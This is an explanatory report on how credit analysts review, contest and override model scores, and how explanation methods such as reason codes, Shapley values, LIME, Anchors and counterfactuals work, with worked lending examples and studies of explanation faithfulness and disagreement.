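# Can a credit analyst challenge an AI model's score? Explanations, overrides and the evidence on catching errors

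## What does a credit analyst do with a model's score?

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The score is the model's output for one applicant, either an estimated probability of default or a number that represents it. Lenders use scores because they are quick, cheap and consistent, and often decide credit card applications by score with no human involved. For many other loans, a person makes the final decision. Banks call that person an underwriter, a loan officer or a credit analyst. This report uses "credit analyst" for anyone who decides or reviews applications with a model's score in view.

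One reason to keep an analyst is that models make mistakes and a person might catch them. Many lenders and researchers hope that an explanation of why the model gave an applicant a particular score will help. Experiments can test that hope, but to understand their results we need to know what the analyst receives and what would count as a mistake in it.

### From application to decision

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed electrician applies for a loan. The lender gathers her application form, a credit bureau's report on her past borrowing and, if she is already a customer, its own records of her account.

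In the classic design, a scorecard, each answer earns points and the points add up to the score. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the card-lending manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains where the points come from. Its text dates from March 2007, so it is a guide to how scorecards are built, not to current rules. A modeller takes a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejections, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad, such as payment record, current debts, and time at the same address or with the same employer. For ordinary borrowers, "badly" usually includes falling 90 days behind. The score therefore estimates the chance of that kind of event and is a poor guide to how much money the lender would lose. Newer machine-learning models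 replace the table of points with something much harder to read, but follow the same sequence.

Suppose the model puts the electrician's probability of default at 24%. The lender's cut-off, the score at which its policy changes from approval to refusal, is 20%. Many lenders also set a band around the cut-off for manual review. This one approves automatically below 15%, refuses automatically above 30% and sends everything between to an analyst. The electrician's score is within the band but above the cut-off, so the analyst receives the file as a provisional refusal.

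The analyst compares the file with the documents, perhaps telephones the applicant, and decides. Approving her would be a low-side override, which means lending to someone whose score fails the cut-off. A high-side override is refusing someone whose score passes. According to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, this generally happens when damaging information comes to light. The FDIC also sorts overrides by motive. An informational override is based on a fact outside the score, a policy override on a special rule for some type of application, and an intuitional override on the analyst's judgement alone.

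The analyst then records the reasons for the decision. With reasons and outcomes on file, the lender can later check whether its analysts improve on the model. It can also calculate override rates. For example, 1,000 people might apply, with 700 scoring on the approval side of the cut-off. If analysts refuse 14 of those 700 and approve 15 of the other 300, the high-side override rate is 2%, the low-side rate is 5% and the overall rate is 2.9%. The FDIC warns that a lender with very many overrides might as well have no cut-off. It is also wary of lenders that record no exceptions to policy, because their policies may be too vague for anything to count as an exception.

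In *Bounds for rating override rates*, Tasche (2012) argues that the acceptable override rate depends on the quality of the model, because a model that is poor at separating borrowers who default from those who do not needs more correcting. His proposed ceiling is the share of borrowers the model would misclassify if it had to sort them into two classes, safe and risky. If a lender's override rate is above the ceiling, either its model is worse than it believed or its experts are making sound ratings worse, but the lender cannot tell which from the rate alone.

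### Cards, small firms and corporate borrowers

In consumer credit, the analyst sees only the cases that the system refers and the occasional complaint. Few banks automate lending to small firms to this extent. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), which reports banks' answers about 2022, found that one bank in ten had a scoring system that could at least partly automate some lending other than credit cards. Fewer than one in thirty let such a system approve loans by itself, and fewer than one in a hundred did so for a loan of $250,000. These figures count banks, not loans, so a few large automated lenders could still handle a sizeable share of applications.

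Who makes the lending decision, and what information they use, depends on the size of the bank. The FDIC found that decision-makers meet the applicant at 95% of banks with assets under $500 million and at 24% of banks with more than $50 billion. These meetings are a main source of soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as how an owner explains a bad year. An analyst who has met the applicant can therefore know things the model was never given, and has far more to add than one who works from the same data fields as the model. More people also review large and complicated loans, for which 73% of banks could require three or more levels of approval.

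Tasche describes a three-step process for large companies. A model turns financial ratios and officers' standardised assessments into a score, a table converts the score into a proposed grade, and one or more credit experts accept or replace that grade. If they replace it, they must record both grades and their reasons for the change. Banks often restrict the experts further, for instance by allowing only downgrades or only changes of several grades at once.

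A credit decision made by a person isn't necessarily independent of the model. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes software that scores and benchmarks a company before its banker has spoken to it, and tools bought for data entry that end up drafting the credit memorandum. The article is a lawyer's account of a trend and gives no figure for how many banks work this way.

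### Where the cut-off comes from

Let *g* be the lender's gain on a repaid loan, *l* its loss on a default, and *p* the probability of default. Refusal brings in nothing and costs nothing. Lending pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

With *g* = 100 and *l* = 400, the cut-off is 100/500, or 20%. A loan to an applicant with a 10% default risk is worth 90 − 40 = 50 on average. A loan to the electrician, whose risk is 24%, is worth 76 − 96 = −20. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as if the less likely outcome were true.

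Of 100 applicants like the electrician, about 76 would repay, but the lender turns away all 100. Those 76 refusals are wrong in the sense that the applicants would have repaid, but neither the model nor the policy has malfunctioned. An applicant who says "I would have paid it back" may well be right, but that doesn't show that her score was wrong.

The cut-off also depends on the loan. If the electrician pledges her van and the loss on default falls to 200, the formula gives a cut-off of 100/300, about 33%, and her 24% passes without anyone disputing the score. In practice, managers seldom use such a simple formula. They weigh the revenue from a higher approval rate against the extra bad accounts. The FDIC notes that moving the cut-off is among the most common and easiest responses when losses drift, so an applicant who fails in March could pass in October with the same score.

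Elkan also points out an accounting error in the German credit data, a public set of loan applications. The table published with the data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the lender with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Measured from the lender's position before it decides, the entries should be +1 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for any refusal. The cut-off is a one-in-six chance of default under either table, but the published one can give the wrong total when adding up the cost of an analyst's errors. For example, replacing one repaid loan, one default, one refusal of a good customer and one refusal of an applicant who would have defaulted with four repaid loans improves the lender's position by 8, but the published table gives 6.

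According to *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a single cut-off is the best rule only if the probability of default moves in one direction as the score rises. If borrowers with better scores default more often somewhere along the scale, the score itself is suspect.

### Why one default proves little

Suppose the analyst approves the electrician and she defaults. Her default alone doesn't show that the model was right and the analyst wrong, just as a default by a borrower scored at 3% wouldn't show that the model was wrong. A 3% estimate means that about three in a hundred such borrowers are expected to default, and this borrower may be one of them. Tasche makes the same point about a borrower whom experts move to a better grade and who then defaults. The default could be bad luck, and only a significant number of such cases would show that the experts are biased.

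The test of a probability is a group. Collect the applicants who scored near 24% and count the defaults; if about 24 in every 100 default, the scores are calibrated at that level. The FDIC gives the example of a bureau's chart that predicts one bad account in 20 at some score while the bank experiences five in 20. Numbers matter here. With only 20 accounts, each carrying a true 5% risk, at least one default would turn up about 64% of the time, so a single default is no evidence of anything. Five or more would turn up about once in 400 times. (That assumes that the borrowers default independently of one another, which in a recession they do not.)

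A well-calibrated model can still be useless or wrong about particular groups. A model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless because it would not rank anyone. If half the applicants scored at 24% are employees who default at 18% and half are self-employed people who default at 30%, the score is right for the group as a whole but too high for the employees and too low for the self-employed. The lender also sees outcomes only for people it lent to, so it can count its wrong approvals but mostly has to guess at its wrong refusals. Modellers fill this gap by making assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved.

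### Five grounds for a challenge

If the outcome cannot show that a score was wrong, an analyst who wants to challenge the score has to find fault with something else. The analyst can check five things.

The credit record may be wrong. The FDIC reports that some banks have not told the bureaus their customers' credit limits, and a model may then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the limit. If the electrician has a card with a limit of 10,000, has never owed more than 2,000 and owes 1,800 today, the model receives a utilisation of 90% instead of the true 18%. An analyst can confirm the limit with one statement from the card issuer.

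The model may lack a relevant fact. She has just signed a two-year maintenance contract, and the form has no field for contracts. This is the classic reason for an informational override. Tasche quotes the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, which wants human judgement in the process because models generally use only part of the available information. The risk is double counting, which happens if the analyst favours her for punctual payments that are already included in her score.

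The applicant may differ from the people whose records were used to build the model. The FDIC says that, in most cases, a lender should use a model only for the product, range of loan sizes and market it was developed for. A model fitted to salaried employees may overestimate or underestimate a sole trader's risk, so the mismatch is a reason to gather more evidence but not yet a reason to lend.

The model's logic may be faulty or discriminatory. It may contain a formula error, rely on a skewed sample, or use a characteristic that the law forbids, such as race, or one that closely tracks it. An analyst can suspect a fault from a single file, for example if a higher income lowers the score, but can rarely prove it from that file alone. An override would help the electrician but would not correct the model for later applicants.

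Finally, the refusal may be a mistake even though the score is sound, because someone misapplied the policy or the cut-off. A lender can set different cut-offs for different populations, and someone may have judged her secured loan against the cut-off for unsecured loans.

These grounds call for different actions, which people easily confuse. Understanding a score means knowing what drove it, which doesn't change the score or the decision. Correcting its data means fixing an input and running the model again. If that lowers the electrician's score from 24% to 14%, she passes without an override. Contesting a score means disputing it on stated grounds and getting an answer, which may be that the refusal stands. Overriding means leaving the score at 24% but making a different decision from the one it would give. An analyst can make an intuitional override without stating any grounds, so a high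 override rate is not evidence that analysts are contesting scores well.

### Who needs which explanation

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a lending example to argue that explanations should differ by reader. In the example, a refused applicant wants to know the main reasons and what she could change, while a bank executive wants to understand how the whole model behaves. A loan officer wants to check whether a recommendation is justified, and for an approved applicant the paper suggests showing the officer similar people who were also approved.

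The researchers wrote these scenarios to organise a software toolkit, and they are not findings about what loan officers ask for. The similar approved cases suggested for the officer can also build confidence in an approval but help little in questioning it. An analyst looking for an error needs to see which facts the model never had and which inputs it received, so as to compare those inputs with the documents. The applicant's list of things to change is little help with this, because advice to reduce her card utilisation is useless if the 90% figure was wrong.

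The model validator, who tests the model independently of its developers, works on the fourth ground and much of the third. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank supervisors issued jointly in April, describes the task as examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it as conditions change. It calls for "effective challenge" by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. An analyst disputing one score usually has neither the data nor the standing to do this. The validator does not normally hear about details such as the electrician's contract, but can learn of them from the override record. Tasche recommends analysing the recorded reasons because they may reveal risk factors that the model misses. If analysts cite a signed maintenance contract in forty files in a year,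 for example, the validator has a candidate for a new variable.

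## How is a score explained?

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which account for one applicant's score, from global explanations, which describe how the model behaves on average across many applicants. An analyst reviewing a single applicant needs a local explanation.

Software can compute a local explanation in several ways. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) showed people loan applications with four styles of explanation: the weight of each input, similar past cases, a rule, and a change that would reverse the decision. Because each style gives different information, two correct explanations of the same score can differ on what mattered most.

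A small model with three inputs is enough to show how each method works. Let *u* be the share of the credit limit in use, *m* the number of missed payments and *t* the months in the current job. The model is

$$z = -3 + 2u + 0.8m - 0.02t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of default and *z* is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A *z* of zero means default and repayment are equally likely, and a negative *z* means repayment is more likely. Modellers like this scale because it lets them add the effects of the inputs.

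The average applicant uses 40% of the limit, has 0.25 missed payments and has spent 50 months in the job. That gives log-odds of −3.0, or a 4.7% probability of default. A warehouse worker who applies uses 90% of his limit, has two missed payments and started his job ten months ago. His log-odds are −3 + 1.8 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, or a 55% probability of default. The cut-off is 20%, or about −1.39 in log-odds, so the lender refuses him. At the lender described earlier, 55% is above the band for manual review, so an analyst would see his file only if he complained.

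### Points and reason codes

In a linear model like this one, an input's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from this case. Measured against the average applicant, the contributions are:

- utilisation: 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0
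- missed payments: 0.8 × (2 − 0.25) = 1.4
- time in the job: −0.02 × (10 − 50) = 0.8

They add up to 3.2, exactly the gap between 0.2 and −3.0.

A scorecard expresses the same sum in points. If the lender deducts 100 points for each unit of log-odds, a missed payment lowers the score by 80 points, every ten percentage points of utilisation lower it by 20, and each month in the job raises it by 2. The warehouse worker scores 140 points below the average applicant on missed payments, 100 below on utilisation and 80 below on time in the job. To produce reason codes, the software ranks these shortfalls and prints the standard statement for each of the largest, perhaps "recent missed payments" and then "balances high relative to limits".

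Real scorecards usually sort each input into categories first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the standard method. Each category gets a "weight of evidence", which measures how common the category is among defaulters compared with people who repaid. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers used more than 80% of their credit limit, the weight for that category is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The modeller then multiplies the weight by a regression coefficient that takes the other inputs into account. Everyone in a category gets the same weight, so an applicant who uses 85% of their limit loses the same number of points for it whether they have fifteen years of clean credit history or two years with recent arrears.

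Suppose that the two missed payments belong to someone else with a similar name. With *m* = 0, the log-odds fall to −1.4 and the probability of default to 19.8%, so the warehouse worker passes. The reason codes listed the decisive entry first, but they did not show that it was false, because two missed payments add 1.4 to the log-odds whoever missed them. An analyst could find the error only by checking the payment records.

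To correct the entry, the analyst has to enter the true value and run the model again. Subtracting the entry's contribution of 1.4 does not correct it, because that treats the applicant as having the average of 0.25 missed payments. His probability would then be 23.1%, which still fails.

### Shapley values

In most machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, the lender could add a term 0.8*um* to the formula, so that missed payments count for more when the borrower is close to the limit. The effect of utilisation would then depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, one at a time, from the average applicant's values to the warehouse worker's. Changing utilisation while missed payments are still at 0.25 raises the log-odds by 1.1, but changing it after missed payments have reached 2 raises them by 1.8. Neither order is more correct than the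 other.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Utilisation comes before missed payments in half of the orders, so its value is the midpoint of its two possible contributions, 1.45. Missed payments contribute 1.96 or 2.66, depending on the order, for an average of 2.31. Time in the job contributes 0.8 in every order. The three values add up to 4.56, the whole gap between the two applicants under the new formula.

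For a model with a set *N* of *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a set of inputs that have already changed, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when those inputs have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The bracket is the effect of changing input *i* next. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 when *i* goes first and 1/3 when it goes last. When *i* goes second, either of the other two inputs can come first, and the fraction is 1/6 for each. In the original formula, without the extra term, the order doesn't change any input's effect, so the Shapley values are the 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8 found above.

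Vendors often defend Shapley values as the only method with certain desirable properties. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists these properties: inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares, an input that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares for the sum of two games equal the sums of the shares from each game. But the proof takes *v* as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that developers define *v* in different ways, mainly in how they fill in the inputs outside *S*. Two lenders can therefore report different Shapley values for the same score.

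Another difficulty is that an exact calculation against one reference record needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, which means 8 outputs for three inputs and about a million for twenty. Software for larger models usually takes a random sample of input orders and reference records, which adds noise. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) measured this noise in a model that predicts hourly bicycle hire. With 100 sampled references, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5.1.

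Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. In the same bicycle example, the hour made the largest contribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average contribution was about 3 because positive and negative values cancelled.

### Compared with whom?

Merrick and Taly treat a set of Shapley values as explaining why an applicant received one score rather than the scores of others, so the explanation depends on who the others are. The table shows the contributions to the warehouse worker's score under the original formula, measured against three references.

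| Reference | Utilisation, missed payments, months in job | Reference's probability of default | Utilisation | Missed payments | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.4, 0.25, 50 | 4.7% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Applicants approved near the cut-off | 0.5, 1.5, 50 | 14.2% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Best value of every input | 0, 0, 240 | 0.04% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

Missed payments are the largest reason in the first row and the smallest in the second, although the applicant and the model are the same. The people approved near the cut-off had missed 1.5 payments on average, so his two missed payments hardly distinguish him from them. If those missed payments are not his, an analyst who checks the list from the top down would reach the false entry first in the first case and last in the second.

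Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a reference like the one in the third row, with every input at or near its best value. They think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Here the best value for time in the job is twenty years, which few applicants could match, and using it makes job tenure the main reason.

The sign of a contribution can also change. The warehouse worker's two missed payments would count in his favour, by 0.8, if he were compared with refused applicants who averaged three. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives an invented credit example in which one customer's wages raise the score more than any other input when the customer is compared with all customers, but lower it the most when the comparison is with customers who repaid. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly warns about using the whole training set as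 the reference, because an input can then seem to protect a rejected applicant from rejection.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of comparison applicants changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated credit bureau records, fitted a machine-learning model and explained 2,000 refusals, comparing each with 50 applicants who had only just passed. They did this once with 50 drawn at random from that group and once with the 50 whom the model's decision trees sorted most like the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had written it, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

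They describe one refused applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large. This person had one account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a card limit of about $31,000. In the comparison with the random group, late payment contributed 1.87, while card use contributed almost nothing (−0.07) because that group also used 53% on average. Everyone in the closely matched group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits. In that comparison, the contribution of late payment fell to 0.61 and that of card use rose to 1.14.

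Changing the reference group doesn't always change the main reason for a score. Merrick and Taly explained why a model trained on Lending Club data rejected a borrower with a high income. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most, whether they compared him with all applicants or only with accepted ones. But income, debt-to-income ratio and credit score contributed almost nothing in the first comparison and 0.02 to 0.03 each in the second, against 0.11 for recent accounts.

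The right reference depends on the question. Comparing an applicant with approved applicants near the cut-off helps explain why he was refused when they were approved, while comparing him with the average applicant shows what is unusual about his risk. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretation of US Regulation B, the rule on giving reasons for a refusal, describes both kinds of comparison. Because the reference can differ, an analyst needs to see its values next to the contributions. Kumar and colleagues add that an average may not correspond to any possible person. For example, the average number of missed payments could be 0.25, but a real applicant can only have missed a whole number.

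### Decision trees and overlapping inputs

Many newer credit models are tree ensembles. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether utilisation is above 85%, and assigns the same value to everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf. An ensemble combines the values from hundreds of trees. It has no coefficient for utilisation, and the effect of utilisation on the score depends on the answers to the other questions. TreeSHAP, a widely used program for these models, avoids testing every subset of inputs. As Kumar and colleagues explain, it estimates the effect of a missing input from the proportions of training cases that fall into each leaf.

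Trees also cause problems because their scores change in steps. If a tree splits applicants at 85%, those at 84.9% and 85.1% can get different scores while those at 86% and 99% get the same one. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender cannot reasonably explain a refusal that depends on such a small difference, though they concede that the steps may be small in a large ensemble. They also want models to be consistent with what credit experts know, because otherwise the stated reasons will make no sense. For example, more missed payments should never lower the estimated risk.

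Overlapping inputs are harder to handle. Suppose a model uses the card balance, the limit and the utilisation. The applicant owes 9,000 on a limit of 10,000, and the reference person owes 2,000 on a limit of 5,000. Changing one input at a time can produce a record with a balance of 9,000, a limit of 5,000 and a utilisation of 40%. No such record can exist, and the training data contained none, yet the explanation uses the model's output for it.

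The alternative is to fill in the missing inputs only with values from people who resemble the applicant on the known ones. This avoids impossible records but can attribute part of the score to inputs that the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly show this with an invented model that recommends all men and no women for a removals job. Because men in their data tend to be better lifters, this version of the calculation attributes the recommendation equally to sex and lifting ability. A reviewer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model used lifting ability.

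When inputs overlap, the explanation also splits a reason between them, so each part looks weaker. Suppose the lender records missed payments in two identical fields and the fitted model gives each half the weight. The warehouse worker's score is still 55%, but each field now contributes 0.7, so utilisation, at 1.0, becomes the leading reason. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds the same kind of split between correlated inputs when the calculation fills in missing values from similar people.

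The usual remedy is to treat related inputs as one. Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated data for 50,000 card customers. For one high-risk applicant, three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 17% and 29% of the gap from the reference, and the age of the credit history accounted for 27%. Grouped together, the three debt measures accounted for 76%. But if balance, limit and utilisation form one group, the analyst can't tell from its contribution which of the three to question.

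### Neither a cause nor advice

A contribution describes the model's arithmetic and doesn't show that the input causes default. People who have just started a job may default more often because they are younger or have less saved. If so, another 40 months with the same employer would improve the warehouse worker's score without necessarily making him less likely to default.

An input can contribute a lot to a score while adding little information about risk. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, card borrowing contributed 0.42 on average to the gap between refused and passing applicants. Once the rest of the record was known, it added only 0.19 to the log-odds of default, because late payments and recent credit applications already reflected much of the same financial stress.

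A contribution also doesn't show the borrower what to do. If the warehouse worker paid his card down from 90% to 40% of the limit, the utilisation contribution would disappear, but his probability of default would still be 31%. He cannot undo a missed payment. In a model with curves, a contribution can even suggest a change in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (*x* − 1)², where a higher score is better and the average *x* is 0. The score is highest at *x* = 1, so any increase from there would lower it. Yet someone with *x* = 1 gets a positive contribution of 2 and might conclude that a higher *x* would help.

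### Local approximations and rules

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that is roughly accurate for records similar to a single applicant's. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and has the model score each one. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. These coefficients estimate how the score would change if the record were slightly different.

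In the warehouse worker's case, a linear formula fitted to log-odds would recover the original coefficients. In one fitted to probabilities in a very small neighbourhood, each missed payment would add about 20 percentage points and each ten points of utilisation about 5, while each month in the job would take off about half a point. These figures are good guides to small changes. If the analyst uses them to estimate the effect of removing both missed payments, they give a probability of 15.4%, while the model gives 19.8%. For the average applicant, they give minus 24%, which is impossible. This is why Nair and colleagues reject local linear models for explaining refusals when the refused applicant and the approved reference are far apart. The answer also depends on how widely the software varies the copies, and there is no standard setting for every model.

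Anchors, a later method from the same researchers, looks for a rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision. It starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time from the applicant's record. For each candidate rule, it generates records that meet the conditions but vary in everything else. The rule's precision is the share of these records that get the same decision as the applicant. The search stops when the estimated precision passes a target, often 95%, and gives priority to rules with high coverage, meaning those that apply to many applicants.

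For the warehouse worker, a candidate rule is to refuse anyone with at least two missed payments and at least 90% of the limit in use. Under the formula, an applicant who meets both conditions can pass only with at least 90 months in the job. If 97% of the generated records have shorter tenures, the rule's precision is at least 97%. Adding the condition "less than 90 months in the job" raises the precision to 100% but lowers the coverage. An analyst can see from the rule that an extra year or two of employment would not have changed the outcome. The rule doesn't show how the conditions rank or how close the applicant came to passing.

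### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the application for the decision to change. The basic calculation looks for the nearest record that passes:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x') \le 0.20$$

where *x* is the applicant's record, *x′* the altered one and *d* a measure of the distance between them. For the warehouse worker, each of these changes brings the log-odds to −1.4 and the probability to 19.8%:

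- no missed payments instead of two
- 10% of the limit in use instead of 90%
- 90 months in the job instead of 10
- one missed payment and 50% of the limit in use

Which counterfactual is "nearest" depends on how the developer compares a missed payment with a month of employment, and the data do not determine that comparison. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) therefore returns several answers. It searches for a set of records that get the other decision, favoring records that are close to the original and different from one another. For inputs the applicant cannot change, the user can hold the value constant or limit its range.

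Nair and colleagues also mention the problem that the modeller estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data. All four records pass by 0.2 percentage points, so a slightly different sample of past borrowers could have put them on the refusal side. An applicant who spends a year following such advice may also find that the lender has changed its model or its cut-off.

An analyst can also check whether any item on the same list is already true. The lender's documents could show that the payments were not missed or that the card balance is out of date. The analyst can use the counterfactual to judge whether the check is worth the time, because it shows that a correction of this size would change the decision.

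A score can also be explained by showing similar past applicants instead of inputs. ProtoDash, which Arya and colleagues include in their toolkit for loan officers, selects past applicants who resemble the present one and gives each a weight. It adds cases one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the match between the weighted group and the applicant, and adjusts the weights as it goes. For the warehouse worker, it might choose someone with 88% utilisation, two missed payments and twelve months in the job, and give less weight to someone with 95% utilisation, one missed payment and eight months in the job. The officer can then compare whole files, including any notes the model never used.

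An explanation by example shows the analyst similar past applicants and what happened to them. Which applicants the software picks depends on how it measures similarity and on whether the current applicant's record is accurate. If the record includes someone else's missed payments, the software will pick the wrong people. It often can't show what happened to applicants who were refused, because the lender never sees their outcomes.

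The toolkit also includes TED, a method that learns from loan officers' past decisions and their written reasons for them. For a new applicant, it predicts both a decision and a reason in the officers' own words. The lender must already have recorded such reasons. Because the output is a prediction of what an officer would have written, it doesn't show how the credit model calculated the score.

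## Can an explanation misrepresent the model?

A note in the warehouse worker's file states that the lender refused him because his income was too low for the loan. Income isn't one of the model's three inputs, so the note is wrong about the model, even though most credit analysts would find that reason believable.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes for this applicant, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. The note is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation showing that a higher income raised an applicant's estimated risk sounds wrong but may be faithful. If it is, the model has a fault, and an analyst who ignores odd-sounding explanations will miss it.

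An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the data are wrong. The warehouse worker's reason codes listed someone else's missed payments, but they were faithful because the model had used those payments.

### How to test faithfulness

Researchers test an explanation by changing the applicant's record and measuring how the score changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several such tests. If the explanation is accurate, the score should change a lot in a removal test, which takes out the inputs the explanation names, and hardly at all in a retention test, which keeps only those inputs. A third test checks whether the contribution it assigns to each input predicts how the score changes when the inputs change.

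They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model starts every applicant at a 5% probability of default. It adds 45 percentage points for a bankruptcy or at least three missed payments, but only once if the applicant has both. It adds another 5 points for using more than 80% of a card limit. An applicant with all three problems scores 55%.

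One explanation names the bankruptcy and another names the card use. Removing the bankruptcy leaves the score at 55%, because the missed payments still trigger the 45 points, while removing the card use lowers it to 50%. The card-use explanation therefore does better on the removal test. But it does worse on the retention test, because the card use alone would give a score of only 10%, compared with 50% for the bankruptcy alone.

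Both tests describe the model correctly. If the bankruptcy belongs to someone else, the analyst needs the removal result, because it shows that correcting this entry alone won't change the score. Someone asking whether a bankruptcy is enough for a refusal needs the retention result. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims, which depends on its use. A vendor who advertises faithful explanations should therefore be able to say which test they passed.

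The results also depend on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) ran a faithfulness check on groups of models that predict about equally well. SHAP (the best-known software for Shapley values) and LIME each failed 6% of the time on Californian house prices. On wine ratings, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Neither data set is about credit, but the difference between them is a reason for a lender to run the check on its own applicants' data.

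### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation said a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely and another said it had made refusal less likely.

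The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets, including the German credit data. They measured whether two explanations named the same top inputs, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on a criminal-justice data set with seven. Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for a logistic regression. The researchers suggest that complex models may be harder for any of the methods to approximate.

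But two methods can disagree even when both are correct. A gradient method measures how quickly the output rises with each input. For the warehouse worker's log-odds, it gives the coefficients, which are 2 for utilisation, 0.8 for missed payments and −0.02 for each month in the job. His Shapley values, measured against the average applicant, are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8. The gradient ranks utilisation first, but the Shapley values rank missed payments first. The two methods also give time in the job opposite signs, because an extra month would lower his risk but his short time there raises it relative to the average applicant's. The gradient ranking depends on the units too. If the lender recorded utilisation in percentage points, its coefficient would be 0.02 and missed payments would come first.

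An analyst who sees two conflicting lists should therefore first find out what each one measures. Few people seem to have a method for this. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to graduate students, researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

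*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports similar results on the same credit data. All the versions of SHAP ranked the same ten inputs as most important, and LIME also identified six of them. The agreement among the SHAP versions is weak evidence that they are right, because they all estimate Shapley values and can have the same faults.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods disagree less, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). However, two methods can agree and both be wrong.

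### When small changes alter the reasons

Some methods use random sampling, so they can give different reasons for the same score when run again. The order of the reasons is least reliable when their contributions are close in size. For example, an error of 0.3 in the contribution of utilisation or time in the job could swap the warehouse worker's second and third reasons.

The stability of the reasons also depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) calculated a stability index for LIME explanations of four kinds of tree model on the German credit data. The index was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a popular program for building tree ensembles. The study also found LIME less stable than SHAP, while *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* ranks LIME as the most stable method on the same data. The two studies define stability differently,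 so a lender can't compare their figures. A method that gave every applicant the same reason would be perfectly stable but useless.

Some changes to how inputs are represented have little effect on explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands, as scorecards do. A model trained on the bands was almost as accurate as the original. The explanations typically changed by 0.020 for SHAP and 0.007 for LIME on a normalised scale, and most of LIME's change was no larger than its random noise.

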